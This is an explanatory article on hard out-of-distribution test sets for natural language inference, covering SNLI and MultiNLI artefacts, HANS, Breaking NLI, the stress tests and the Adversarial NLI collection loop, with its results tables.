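# Hard out-of-distribution test sets for natural language inference: how they are built, run and interpreted

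## The inference task and what counts as out of distribution

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging one short text, the hypothesis, against another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. A model picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the two conflict, and *neutral* if the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment. Researchers have used it since the mid-2000s to measure how well programs understand language, partly because question answering and summarisation depend on such inferences.

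By 2020, the best models labeled about nine in ten pairs correctly on the standard tests. Many of them did far worse on pairs written to be harder or collected elsewhere. Researchers have since built many test sets from such pairs, and a low score on one is harder to interpret than it seems.

An example fixes the three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their writers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and a sample hypothesis for each label:

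- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

### What a reader would infer

NLI has never required strict logical implication, in which one statement implies another only if the first cannot be true while the second is false. By that standard the third label would be unjustified, because the premise doesn't rule out some other pets on some other couch.

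The looser standard goes back to a shared competition. Its organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, set out the rules in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* restates their definition, under which a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would normally conclude that H is very probably true. One 2005 item pairs a text about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. He could in theory have survived until 1994, but the organisers labelled the pair true because they accepted very probable inferences. They told annotators to avoid pairs with intermediate probability. They used only the labels true and false, so contradictions and neutral pairs both counted as false.

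*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) uses counterexamples to show that readers infer things a text does not strictly imply, and that a text strictly implies things readers would not infer. A reader told that most of the passengers in a crash survived will infer that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. A reader told that there are Algerians in Paris will infer that there are Algerians in France, which takes geography as well as logic. Strict implication also covers cases that nobody wants to label "entailment". A self-contradictory text strictly implies everything, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas, and a set of axioms strictly implies theorems that no reader would ever spot.

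Korman and colleagues also propose revising the everyday definition so that T entails H if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H asserts from what T asserts. The revision matters for hard test items because if most readers misjudge a tricky pair, their answer is correct under the older definition but wrong under the newer one.

To label a pair of sentences, a reader needs to know whether they describe the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence in which a boat sinks in the Pacific and another in which a boat sinks in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two. Neither assumption works as a general rule. If annotators always assume a single event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts an unrelated sentence about what someone ate for lunch. Almost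 no sentences contradict each other if annotators never assume it, except those that make sweeping universal claims. Bowman and colleagues therefore tied both sentences to one photographed scene, so if one sentence mentions dogs in a field and the other mentions pets on a couch, they are taken to be the same animals.

### SNLI and MultiNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) takes its premises from the captions in Flickr30k, an existing collection of photographs. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false.

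SNLI's captions describe visible scenes, so the corpus rarely deals with time, belief or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method with different premises to build MultiNLI, which draws on ten genres of American English. Five genres (fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine articles, telephone calls and travel guides) appear in the training data. The other five, including fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report, appear only in the development and test data.

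| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Photo captions | Ten genres, written and spoken |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Test pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 words | 22.3 words |
| Checked pairs with a unanimous label | 58.3% | 58.2% |

For the last row, four more workers labelled each test pair without seeing the writer's intended label. A pair keeps a label if at least three of the five votes, including the writer's, agree. Roughly 2% of pairs in each corpus have no such majority, and standard scoring excludes them.

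In both corpora, workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. For a worker paid to write hundreds of "definitely false" sentences about captions, the easiest methods are to negate the premise or swap in an incompatible activity. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) attributes the resulting patterns to this kind of effort-saving. Researchers call a pattern that comes from how people wrote the items and gives away the label an annotation artefact. Williams and colleagues found one in their own data, where 48% of the development pairs containing a negation were contradictions, against about a third of pairs overall. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, and it labelled about 67%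 of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly.

A model trained on such data can therefore learn a shortcut, a rule such as "negation means contradiction" that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid way to decide it. Datasets built from existing sentences rather than newly commissioned ones can also contain shortcuts. The organisers of the 2005 competition noticed afterwards that their annotators had picked more false pairs than true ones among those with very high word overlap, and that this had affected some of the competing systems.

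### Models and their scores

The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items a model labels correctly. With three equally common labels, random guessing gets 33%. Always answering with the most frequent label gets 34.3% on SNLI and 36.5% on the MultiNLI test items from the training genres. Some tests merge neutral and contradiction into one label, "not entailment". On SNLI, this raises the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label to 66%, so an accuracy of 70% may be good or barely better than guessing, depending on the number of labels and how evenly they occur.

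Most of the models in this literature start from pretraining, in which a neural network learns general patterns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network's weights by training it further on a smaller set of solved examples, such as the MultiNLI training pairs. Encoder models, the best known of which is BERT (2018), read the premise and hypothesis together and output one of the labels. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists the MultiNLI accuracies of the main encoder models after fine-tuning: 86.7% for the larger version of BERT, 90.2% for its 2019 successor RoBERTa and 91.1% for the larger version of DeBERTa.

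Researchers can also fine-tune large language models, but more often they leave the weights unchanged and describe the task in the prompt. This is called few-shot prompting if the prompt includes a few solved examples and zero-shot prompting if it includes none. The resulting scores depend on the prompt. Dikaios and colleagues tested five small open models and found that when the prompt contained one solved example, its label made a significant difference for most models, and an entailment example worked best. They also cite earlier work in which two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, reached only about 67% on MultiNLI with multiple-choice prompts. That is well below a fine-tuned BERT from 2018, though both models are old and very small compared with those of late 2026.

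### Out of distribution, relative to a training set

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is a premise and hypothesis pair and y is its label. A test is in-distribution when its items come from the same distribution as the training items, which in practice means held-out items made in the same way. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two distributions differ. Whether a test set is OOD therefore depends on the model's training data, not on how hard the test is. For example, the SNLI test set is in-distribution for a model trained on SNLI and OOD for one trained on MultiNLI.

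The distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), and either can change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a survey of several hundred papers, uses the standard name *covariate shift* for a change in p(x) alone, where the pairs are of a new kind but the rule for labelling them is the same. It uses *label shift* for a change in p(y|x), where the same pair would now get a different label. A fair test of generalisation needs the labelling rule to stay the same, because under label shift a model that has perfectly learned the rule it was taught will be penalised for applying it.

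Something like this seems to have happened in the first experiments with SNLI. Bowman and colleagues trained a recurrent network (a type that predates BERT) on SNLI, where it scored 77.6%, and then tested it on SICK, an older and partly machine-generated NLI set, where it scored 46.7%. The network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected that this was because the task had been presented to the two sets of annotators in subtly different ways. When they trained the network further on SICK's few thousand examples, it reached 80.8%, against 71.3% for a network trained on SICK alone. So training on SNLI had taught the network a good deal that was useful for SICK, even though it had first scored only 46.7% there.

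The risk is smaller between SNLI and MultiNLI. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reasonably assumes that their labels mean the same thing, because the annotation instructions were so similar.

It is also hard to guess from a description of the data how far apart two distributions are. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, then one of the strongest NLI models, on MultiNLI. It scored 72.3% on test items from the five training genres and 72.1% on items from the five unseen genres. The unseen genres are OOD by the definition above, yet accuracy was only 0.2 points lower on them. The same model scored 60.7% on SNLI, even though SNLI's captions are shorter and simpler. An ESIM trained on SNLI reached 86.7% on the same dataset. MultiNLI's seen and unseen genres shared a pool of writers and a collection procedure, which may matter more than the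 genre of the premises. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from its own MultiNLI experiment that what counts as in-distribution for a natural language dataset is ambiguous until it is carefully defined.

Pretraining makes it even harder to say what counts as out of distribution (OOD). A large language model's training data may include test items published years ago, and Hupkes and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot check because developers keep that data private. Researchers who call an NLI test OOD usually mean that its distribution differs from that of the labelled pairs used in fine-tuning, but a model that is only prompted may not have been fine-tuned on any such pairs.

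### Three ways for a test set to differ

Some out-of-distribution test sets take their pairs from a new genre or source, without selecting for what models get wrong. MultiNLI is such a set for a model trained on SNLI, and so is SciTail, which is built from science exam questions. A drop in accuracy on one of these sets measures how much worse the model does on the new material, but doesn't identify which of the many differences from the training data caused the drop.

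Some test sets are selected for difficulty, meaning that the builders keep an item because a model has failed on it. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), writers tried to fool a live model, and only their verified successes went into the test set. The BERT model targeted in the first round scored 91.3% on SNLI and exactly 0% on that round's test set, where blind guessing would have scored 33%. The zero is a result of the filter, and any target model would have scored the same, however good it was, provided the writers could find enough of its errors.

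To test whether a model relies on a specific shortcut, the builder writes items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a model may tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share most of their words. One item that tests for this pairs the premise "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" with the hypothesis "A soup bowl prepares a woman". Every model that Bowman and colleagues tried in 2015 got this pair wrong. All the items in HANS, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, target shortcuts of this kind.

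A challenge set, such as *Adversarial NLI* or HANS, is a test set deliberately built from items that models are expected to get wrong. Surveys classify these items differently. Hupkes and colleagues group adversarial and shortcut-breaking items as "generated shifts", separate from shifts that occur naturally between corpora. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) separates differences between domains from the "distorted features" that a model learns from its training data. Scores are easier to interpret when items filtered for difficulty are distinguished from items built to break a shortcut. A shortcut-breaking set tests a hypothesis about why the model will fail, whereas a difficulty filter selects items by outcome without identifying the reason. Test sets also combine different kinds of shift. The items in *Adversarial NLI* passed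 a difficulty filter, but their premises are also multi-sentence passages, mostly from Wikipedia, which is a new source for a model trained on captions.

### What has been learned?

More recent models still do well on their own test set and badly on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OLMo2 32B, an openly released language model, on just 128 SNLI examples. It averaged 98.0% on SNLI, 84.1% on MultiNLI, 66.7% on HANS, 65.4% on *Adversarial NLI* and 60.7% on SciTail, where chance was 50% on each.

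One common reading, which Hupkes and colleagues describe in a line of research, takes a failure to generalise as proof that the model only appeared to learn the intended task. Boglioni and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which researchers see a high score on one OOD test set and assume that the model has found a sound solution free of shortcuts. Neither conclusion follows from the score alone. A score near 65% could come from a shortcut, but also from wrong or disputed labels, a labelling rule that differs from the training set's, a filter that kept only hard items, or giving the model just 128 examples. The conclusion can also depend on the choice of test. After the same SNLI training, another model in the study, OPT 30B, scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7%, no better than chance, on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that Hupkes and colleagues class with HANS as a challenge set.

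## Building test items around a suspected shortcut

To test whether a model uses a shortcut, researchers first look for a pattern in the training data that tends to go with one label. They then write items that contain the pattern but have a different label. They also write matched items, with similar vocabulary and grammar, on which the shortcut gives the right answer. If the model fails both kinds of item, the sentences may be too hard for it. If it fails only the items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, that is evidence that it uses the shortcut.

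McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give an example in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail the same hypothesis. In both pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. A model that answers "entailment" whenever this happens will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

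### Hypothesis-only tests

One way to find such patterns is to train a hypothesis-only model, a classifier that never sees the premise. The correct label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so this model ought to do no better than always giving the most frequent label. Any accuracy above that shows how well the wording of the hypotheses alone predicts the label.

Gururangan and colleagues got their scores of 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. The baseline of always giving the most frequent label scores roughly 35% on either dataset. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only models also beat this baseline on six of ten NLI datasets.

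To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information is high when a word and a label occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. In SNLI, "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" were associated with entailment because workers had replaced specific words such as "beach", "dog" and "guitar" with general ones. Words that add a detail, such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", were associated with neutral. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction. Sleeping conflicts with almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" probably made the list because so many of the photos show dogs.

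The instructions may have caused some of this. The sample entailment about the two dogs contained both "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral sample ended in a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Such clauses were common in neutral hypotheses. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even the most predictive words were not very frequent, so the classifier's accuracy came from many small clues.

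Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The hard part of the SNLI test set is now known as SNLI-hard. They trained three neural models on the full training data, including the premises. The best model, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI test items from the training genres, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1% respectively.

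The gap of about 20 points doesn't directly measure how much DIIN relied on giveaway words. If a premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis contains the word "animal", the item may be easy for fastText because of the artefact, but it may also be easy for a good model because dogs are animals. The hard part of the test set also still contains artefacts. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, if a filter removes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining hypotheses with "no" are neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a clue to those labels instead.

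Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the giveaways worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. A BERT classifier trained on the hypotheses alone reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, against 72% on the original. GPT-4's training set had about 134,000 pairs and used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, typically to contradict whatever the people in the premise were doing. The labels were mostly right, so checking them would have missed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of a sample of GPT-4's labels. Nie and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models do poorly on *Adversarial NLI*.

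A hypothesis-only model cannot detect a clue that depends on both texts, such as how many words they share. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, checks for this separately with a simple rule that labels the pairs with the highest word overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the lowest as neutral. The rule had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 57.0% on the unfiltered data and 39.7% on the hard version of the finished dataset.

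These checks find patterns in data, but a given model may not use them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both finding patterns and testing whether a model uses them. A language model proposes patterns as short programs that return true or false for each item, and statistical tests keep those that reliably go with a label. Another language model then edits items to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the tested model then assigns a lower probability to the associated label, it was relying on the pattern.

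Of ten patterns found this way in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though that combination multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten. Test items built around it would have targeted a shortcut neither model used. However, the method only finds patterns that fit in a short program, and an edit meant to remove a pattern can change other things too.

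### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) test set around word overlap. It targets three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Pair on which the rule fails | MultiNLI training items for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
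| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts in the upper rows include those below. Items that support the rules far outnumber the exceptions, and the 261 exceptions may not do much to prevent a model from learning the rules. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut about negation to handle those and still use the first shortcut elsewhere.

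For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates (sentence frames with slots for nouns, verbs and other words). The heuristic gives the right answer on five of them and the wrong answer on the other five. The team generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 in total, half of them entailments.

HANS is also designed to rule out other explanations for a failure. Every noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject or object of the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". When an item depends on which constructions a verb allows, that verb appears at least 50 times in each construction in MultiNLI's training data. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment.

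BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS it had these accuracies:

| Heuristic | Correct label is entailment (rule works) | Correct label is non-entailment (rule fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly everything right in one column and nearly everything wrong in the other. The average of all six figures is about 55%, close to what guessing would score on a two-label test, but a model that guessed would get about 50% in every cell. Three older models in the same experiment averaged 50% or 51% because they also answered "entailment" almost every time.

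The average can also hide a large change. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) compared an ordinary BERT with one trained using product of experts, a method in which a small model learns the superficial cues so that the main model depends on them less. The overall HANS score rose only from 63.9% to 66.9%, but accuracy on non-entailment items more than doubled, from 29.3% to 62.2%, while accuracy on entailment items fell from 98.5% to 71.6%.

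HANS is hard for people too. Mechanical Turk workers got 76% of a sample right, even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded everyone who failed simple control items, while three linguists averaged 97%. The workers' accuracy was 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, so their mistakes, unlike the models', didn't follow the heuristics.

BERT's accuracy also varied widely between templates. It got 39% on non-entailment items with a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. The 0% was partly chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training items and the starting weights of the final classification layer. All 100 runs scored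 between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Scores on the non-entailment items for the subsequence heuristic varied less, and no run got more than 14% of them. This training therefore seems to consistently produce a strong preference for "entailment", though the score on a single template may change from run to run.

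To test whether the model or the training data was to blame, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. It might just have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. On one of these, with premises such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", accuracy rose from 1% to 93%. On entailed passive sentences, it fell from 100% to 0%. The only passives left in the added data were non-entailments, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

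Researchers still use HANS as a diagnostic for newer fine-tuned models, including the LLaMA and Qwen models in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026).

### Breaking NLI

McCoy and colleagues kept the words and changed the structure, whereas Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, kept the structure and replaced a single word or short phrase. They made each hypothesis this way from a premise in SNLI's training set, so "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, and three crowd workers checked each pair. The set, called Breaking NLI, has 8,193 items. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

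Models trained on SNLI did much worse on this test set than on SNLI's own. ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and the decomposable attention model, which ignores word order, fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. Adding MultiNLI to the training data reduced ESIM's drop from 22 points to 11. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of word relations, lost only 5 points.

The models' accuracy depended on which word pairs they had seen in contradictions during training. ESIM got 40.2% of the items right when the word pair had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, and 98.5% when it had appeared that way at least 100 times. It scored 96.1% on colours but 3.3% on planets. It scored 99.7% on synonyms, where the right answer is usually entailment, but Glockner and colleagues attributed this to the high word overlap between premise and hypothesis and doubted that the models recognised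 synonyms.

The set has very few matched items of that kind. It contains 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any model Glockner and colleagues tested. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to a model's knowledge of words. They advise against using the set as a main test of NLI because of this imbalance.

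### The NLI stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 errors that one of the best models of the time had made on MultiNLI's development set and sorted them by likely cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%, while 26% had no visible cause. They then generated a large test for each of six causes and ran six pre-BERT models on them. The models had scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on the original development items from MultiNLI's training genres. The table gives their scores on the stress tests made from the same genres, except for the numerical test, which has a separate source.

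| Test | What changes | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | One word of a sentence becomes its opposite | 6.3% to 36.4% |
| Numerical reasoning | Numbers change in a sentence from an algebra problem | 21.2% to 31.3% |
| Word overlap | The hypothesis gains "and true is true" | 47.2% to 58.3% |
| Negation | The hypothesis gains "and false is not true" | 39.5% to 52.4% |
| Length mismatch | The premise gains "and true is true" five times | 48.0% to 63.7% |
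| Spelling errors | One word of the hypothesis gets a typing error | 51.1% to 68.3% |

For the last four tests, the unaltered MultiNLI items serve as the matched set. Adding a statement that is always true doesn't change the correct label, so a drop in accuracy must come from the addition. The antonym test has no such comparison, and every item in it is a contradiction. Its errors are still informative, because about 86% of them were "entailment", the answer a model relying on word overlap would give.

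### Failing for some other reason

A drop in accuracy on a test built around a shortcut doesn't prove that the shortcut caused it. Naik and colleagues designed the negation test because models tend to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average across the six models, but they made no more false "contradiction" errors than before. They wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise.

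The word overlap test has a similar complication because its added words reduce the overlap between premise and hypothesis. It therefore mainly exposes a tendency to answer "neutral" when the two sentences share few words. HANS tests for the opposite tendency, which is to answer "entailment" when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) propose a way to investigate why a model fails a challenge set. They train the model further on a few items from that set, then test it again on both the challenge set and the original data. If it does well on both, they conclude that the original training data lacked something the model could easily learn. If nothing changes, they blame the model. If accuracy on the original data falls, the two datasets probably conflict, for example because one has artefacts that the other lacks.

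They applied this to five of the stress tests and got all three outcomes. Training ESIM on 100 extra items closed more than 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation tests. Further training helped little on spelling errors and length mismatch. On numerical reasoning, 100 items closed the whole gap, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially.

It would be surprising if ESIM had learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The procedure that generated the numerical test items had introduced its own artefact. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those items are neutral. Three rules of this kind are enough to score above 80%.

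A closed gap is also hard to interpret. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on MultiNLI items with "and false is not true" added, and its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%. When they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", the network scored 49%, so it had learned to ignore only the original phrase. ESIM's quick recovery may have been equally narrow, in which case it is weaker evidence of what was missing from MultiNLI than Liu and colleagues suggest.

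### Narrow templates and untested shortcuts

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of items, but items from the same template are nearly the same question. HANS has 30,000 items and only 30 templates, and BERT's accuracy on a single template was often close to 0% or 100%. The effective sample size for judging how well a result generalises is therefore closer to 30.

The sentences can also be strange. One HANS premise reads "The senators paid in the office danced", which means that the senators who received payment in the office danced. Psycholinguists have long used sentences like this because people misread them, so a model's failure on one is weak evidence of a problem peculiar to models. The length mismatch items repeat "and true is true" five times, which few real texts do. Annotators who checked these items agreed with the intended label 85% of the time, similar to the agreement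 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so people can cope with the repetition.

A test set that targets one shortcut gives no information about other shortcuts, and sometimes covers only part of the one it targets. Rajaee and colleagues grouped all SNLI examples by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and tested a MultiNLI-trained BERT model on each group.

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy on entailment | Accuracy on non-entailment |
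|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0 and under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The model showed the strong preference for "entailment" that HANS detects only when every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, and the preference largely disappeared when about one word differed. At low overlap, the model had the opposite bias and missed almost half of the entailments, such as the one from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". HANS has no such items, because its hypotheses use only words from the premise.

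This matters for anyone who uses HANS to judge a remedy. Rajaee and colleagues tried three training methods meant to reduce such biases, including product of experts. The methods generally improved accuracy on non-entailment items with full overlap, as expected from their HANS scores, but not on the low-overlap entailments. Remedies for hypothesis-only cues also don't carry over well to word overlap. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), a model trained to avoid hypothesis-only cues improved less on HANS than one trained to avoid word overlap.

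## Writing items that fool a model: Adversarial NLI

For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie and colleagues paid crowd workers to write hypotheses that one particular model, the adversary model, would label wrongly, and showed them the model's answer after every attempt. The workers searched for the model's weaknesses themselves, rather than starting from a shortcut the researchers already suspected.

Nie and colleagues also wanted a test that would stay hard. Meta AI (2020), the lab where most of the team worked, wrote that fixed test sets had difficulty keeping up with progress in the field. When an adversarial set becomes too easy, researchers can train a stronger model on the items collected so far and ask people to write new items to fool it. Nie and colleagues did this twice, which gave them three rounds of items.

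### The collection loop

Each item went through the same steps:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk received a premise of several sentences and a target label. The instructions described the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two.
2. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the target label. The adversary model labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it had given to each label.
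3. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again with the same premise and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model chose a different label, the worker explained why the target label was right and why the model might have missed it.
5. Two other workers then judged the pair. If both agreed with the writer, the item counted as a verified model error. If they disagreed with each other, a third worker broke the tie.

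Only verified model errors went into the development and test sets. The training set also included unchecked items that the model had labelled correctly, and items for which two verifiers agreed on a label other than the writer's. The team discarded items with no agreement. Judging by the published error rates, fewer than one in ten training items are verified model errors. The test set is therefore not strictly in-distribution even for a model trained on ANLI's training set, because the test items passed a filter that most of the training items did not.

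Workers earned a bonus for each error that the verifiers confirmed. Quick methods such as negating the premise rarely earned the bonus, because a model trained on SNLI would usually label those items correctly. The loop therefore discourages artefacts that the adversary model has already learned, but not new ones.

In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of items, but verifiers confirmed an error on only 18.33% of all items. In rounds 2 and 3, they confirmed about half of the apparent errors. Without verification, a large share of the test items would have had wrong or disputable labels, and a model would have lost points for good answers.

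### Two items in detail

One premise from round 1 describes Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, and lists places where he worked before his assassination. The target label was entailment, and the worker wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia". BERT predicted neutral. The worker explained that an assassination requires another person, and guessed that the model didn't recognise the phrase "laid waste". Both verifiers chose entailment, so the item didn't need a third verifier and went into the development set.

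The worker's guess is plausible, but nobody tested it. "Laid waste to" normally applies to cities or crops, not people, so the phrase is odd for a human reader too. BERT might equally have failed because of "another individual", since the premise never mentions a killer. A matched item with "killed" in place of "laid waste to" would help separate the two explanations. Unlike HANS, ANLI has no such controls and records only the writers' opinions about what went wrong.

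One item from round 2 needed the third verifier. Its premise defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and its hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The target label was contradiction, and the model predicted entailment. The first verifier chose contradiction, the second neutral and the third contradiction, so the item stayed. The neutral label is defensible, since a person can throw a dagger.

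### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and five other kinds of text |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test items | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
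| Verified model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Mean tries (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Mean time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The team used an NLI version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. From round 2 onwards, they trained several RoBERTa models with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. For round 3, they added news, fiction, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, how-to guides, and premises from an older textual entailment competition.

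The verified error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2, which suggests that the second adversary was much harder to fool. The mean number of tries nearly doubled, but the limit also rose from five to ten, which may account for part of the increase. The median, which rose from two to four, is a safer guide because both values are under the old limit.

On Wikipedia premises alone, round 3 was harder for the writers than round 2. The verified error rate fell again, to 6.92%, and the mean number of tries rose to 7.4. Round 3 looks slightly easier overall, but it includes new kinds of premise, so the overall figures aren't directly comparable.

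### Are the later rounds harder?

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned three encoder models from 2018 and 2019 on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the training data from all three rounds. The test labels are balanced, so random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

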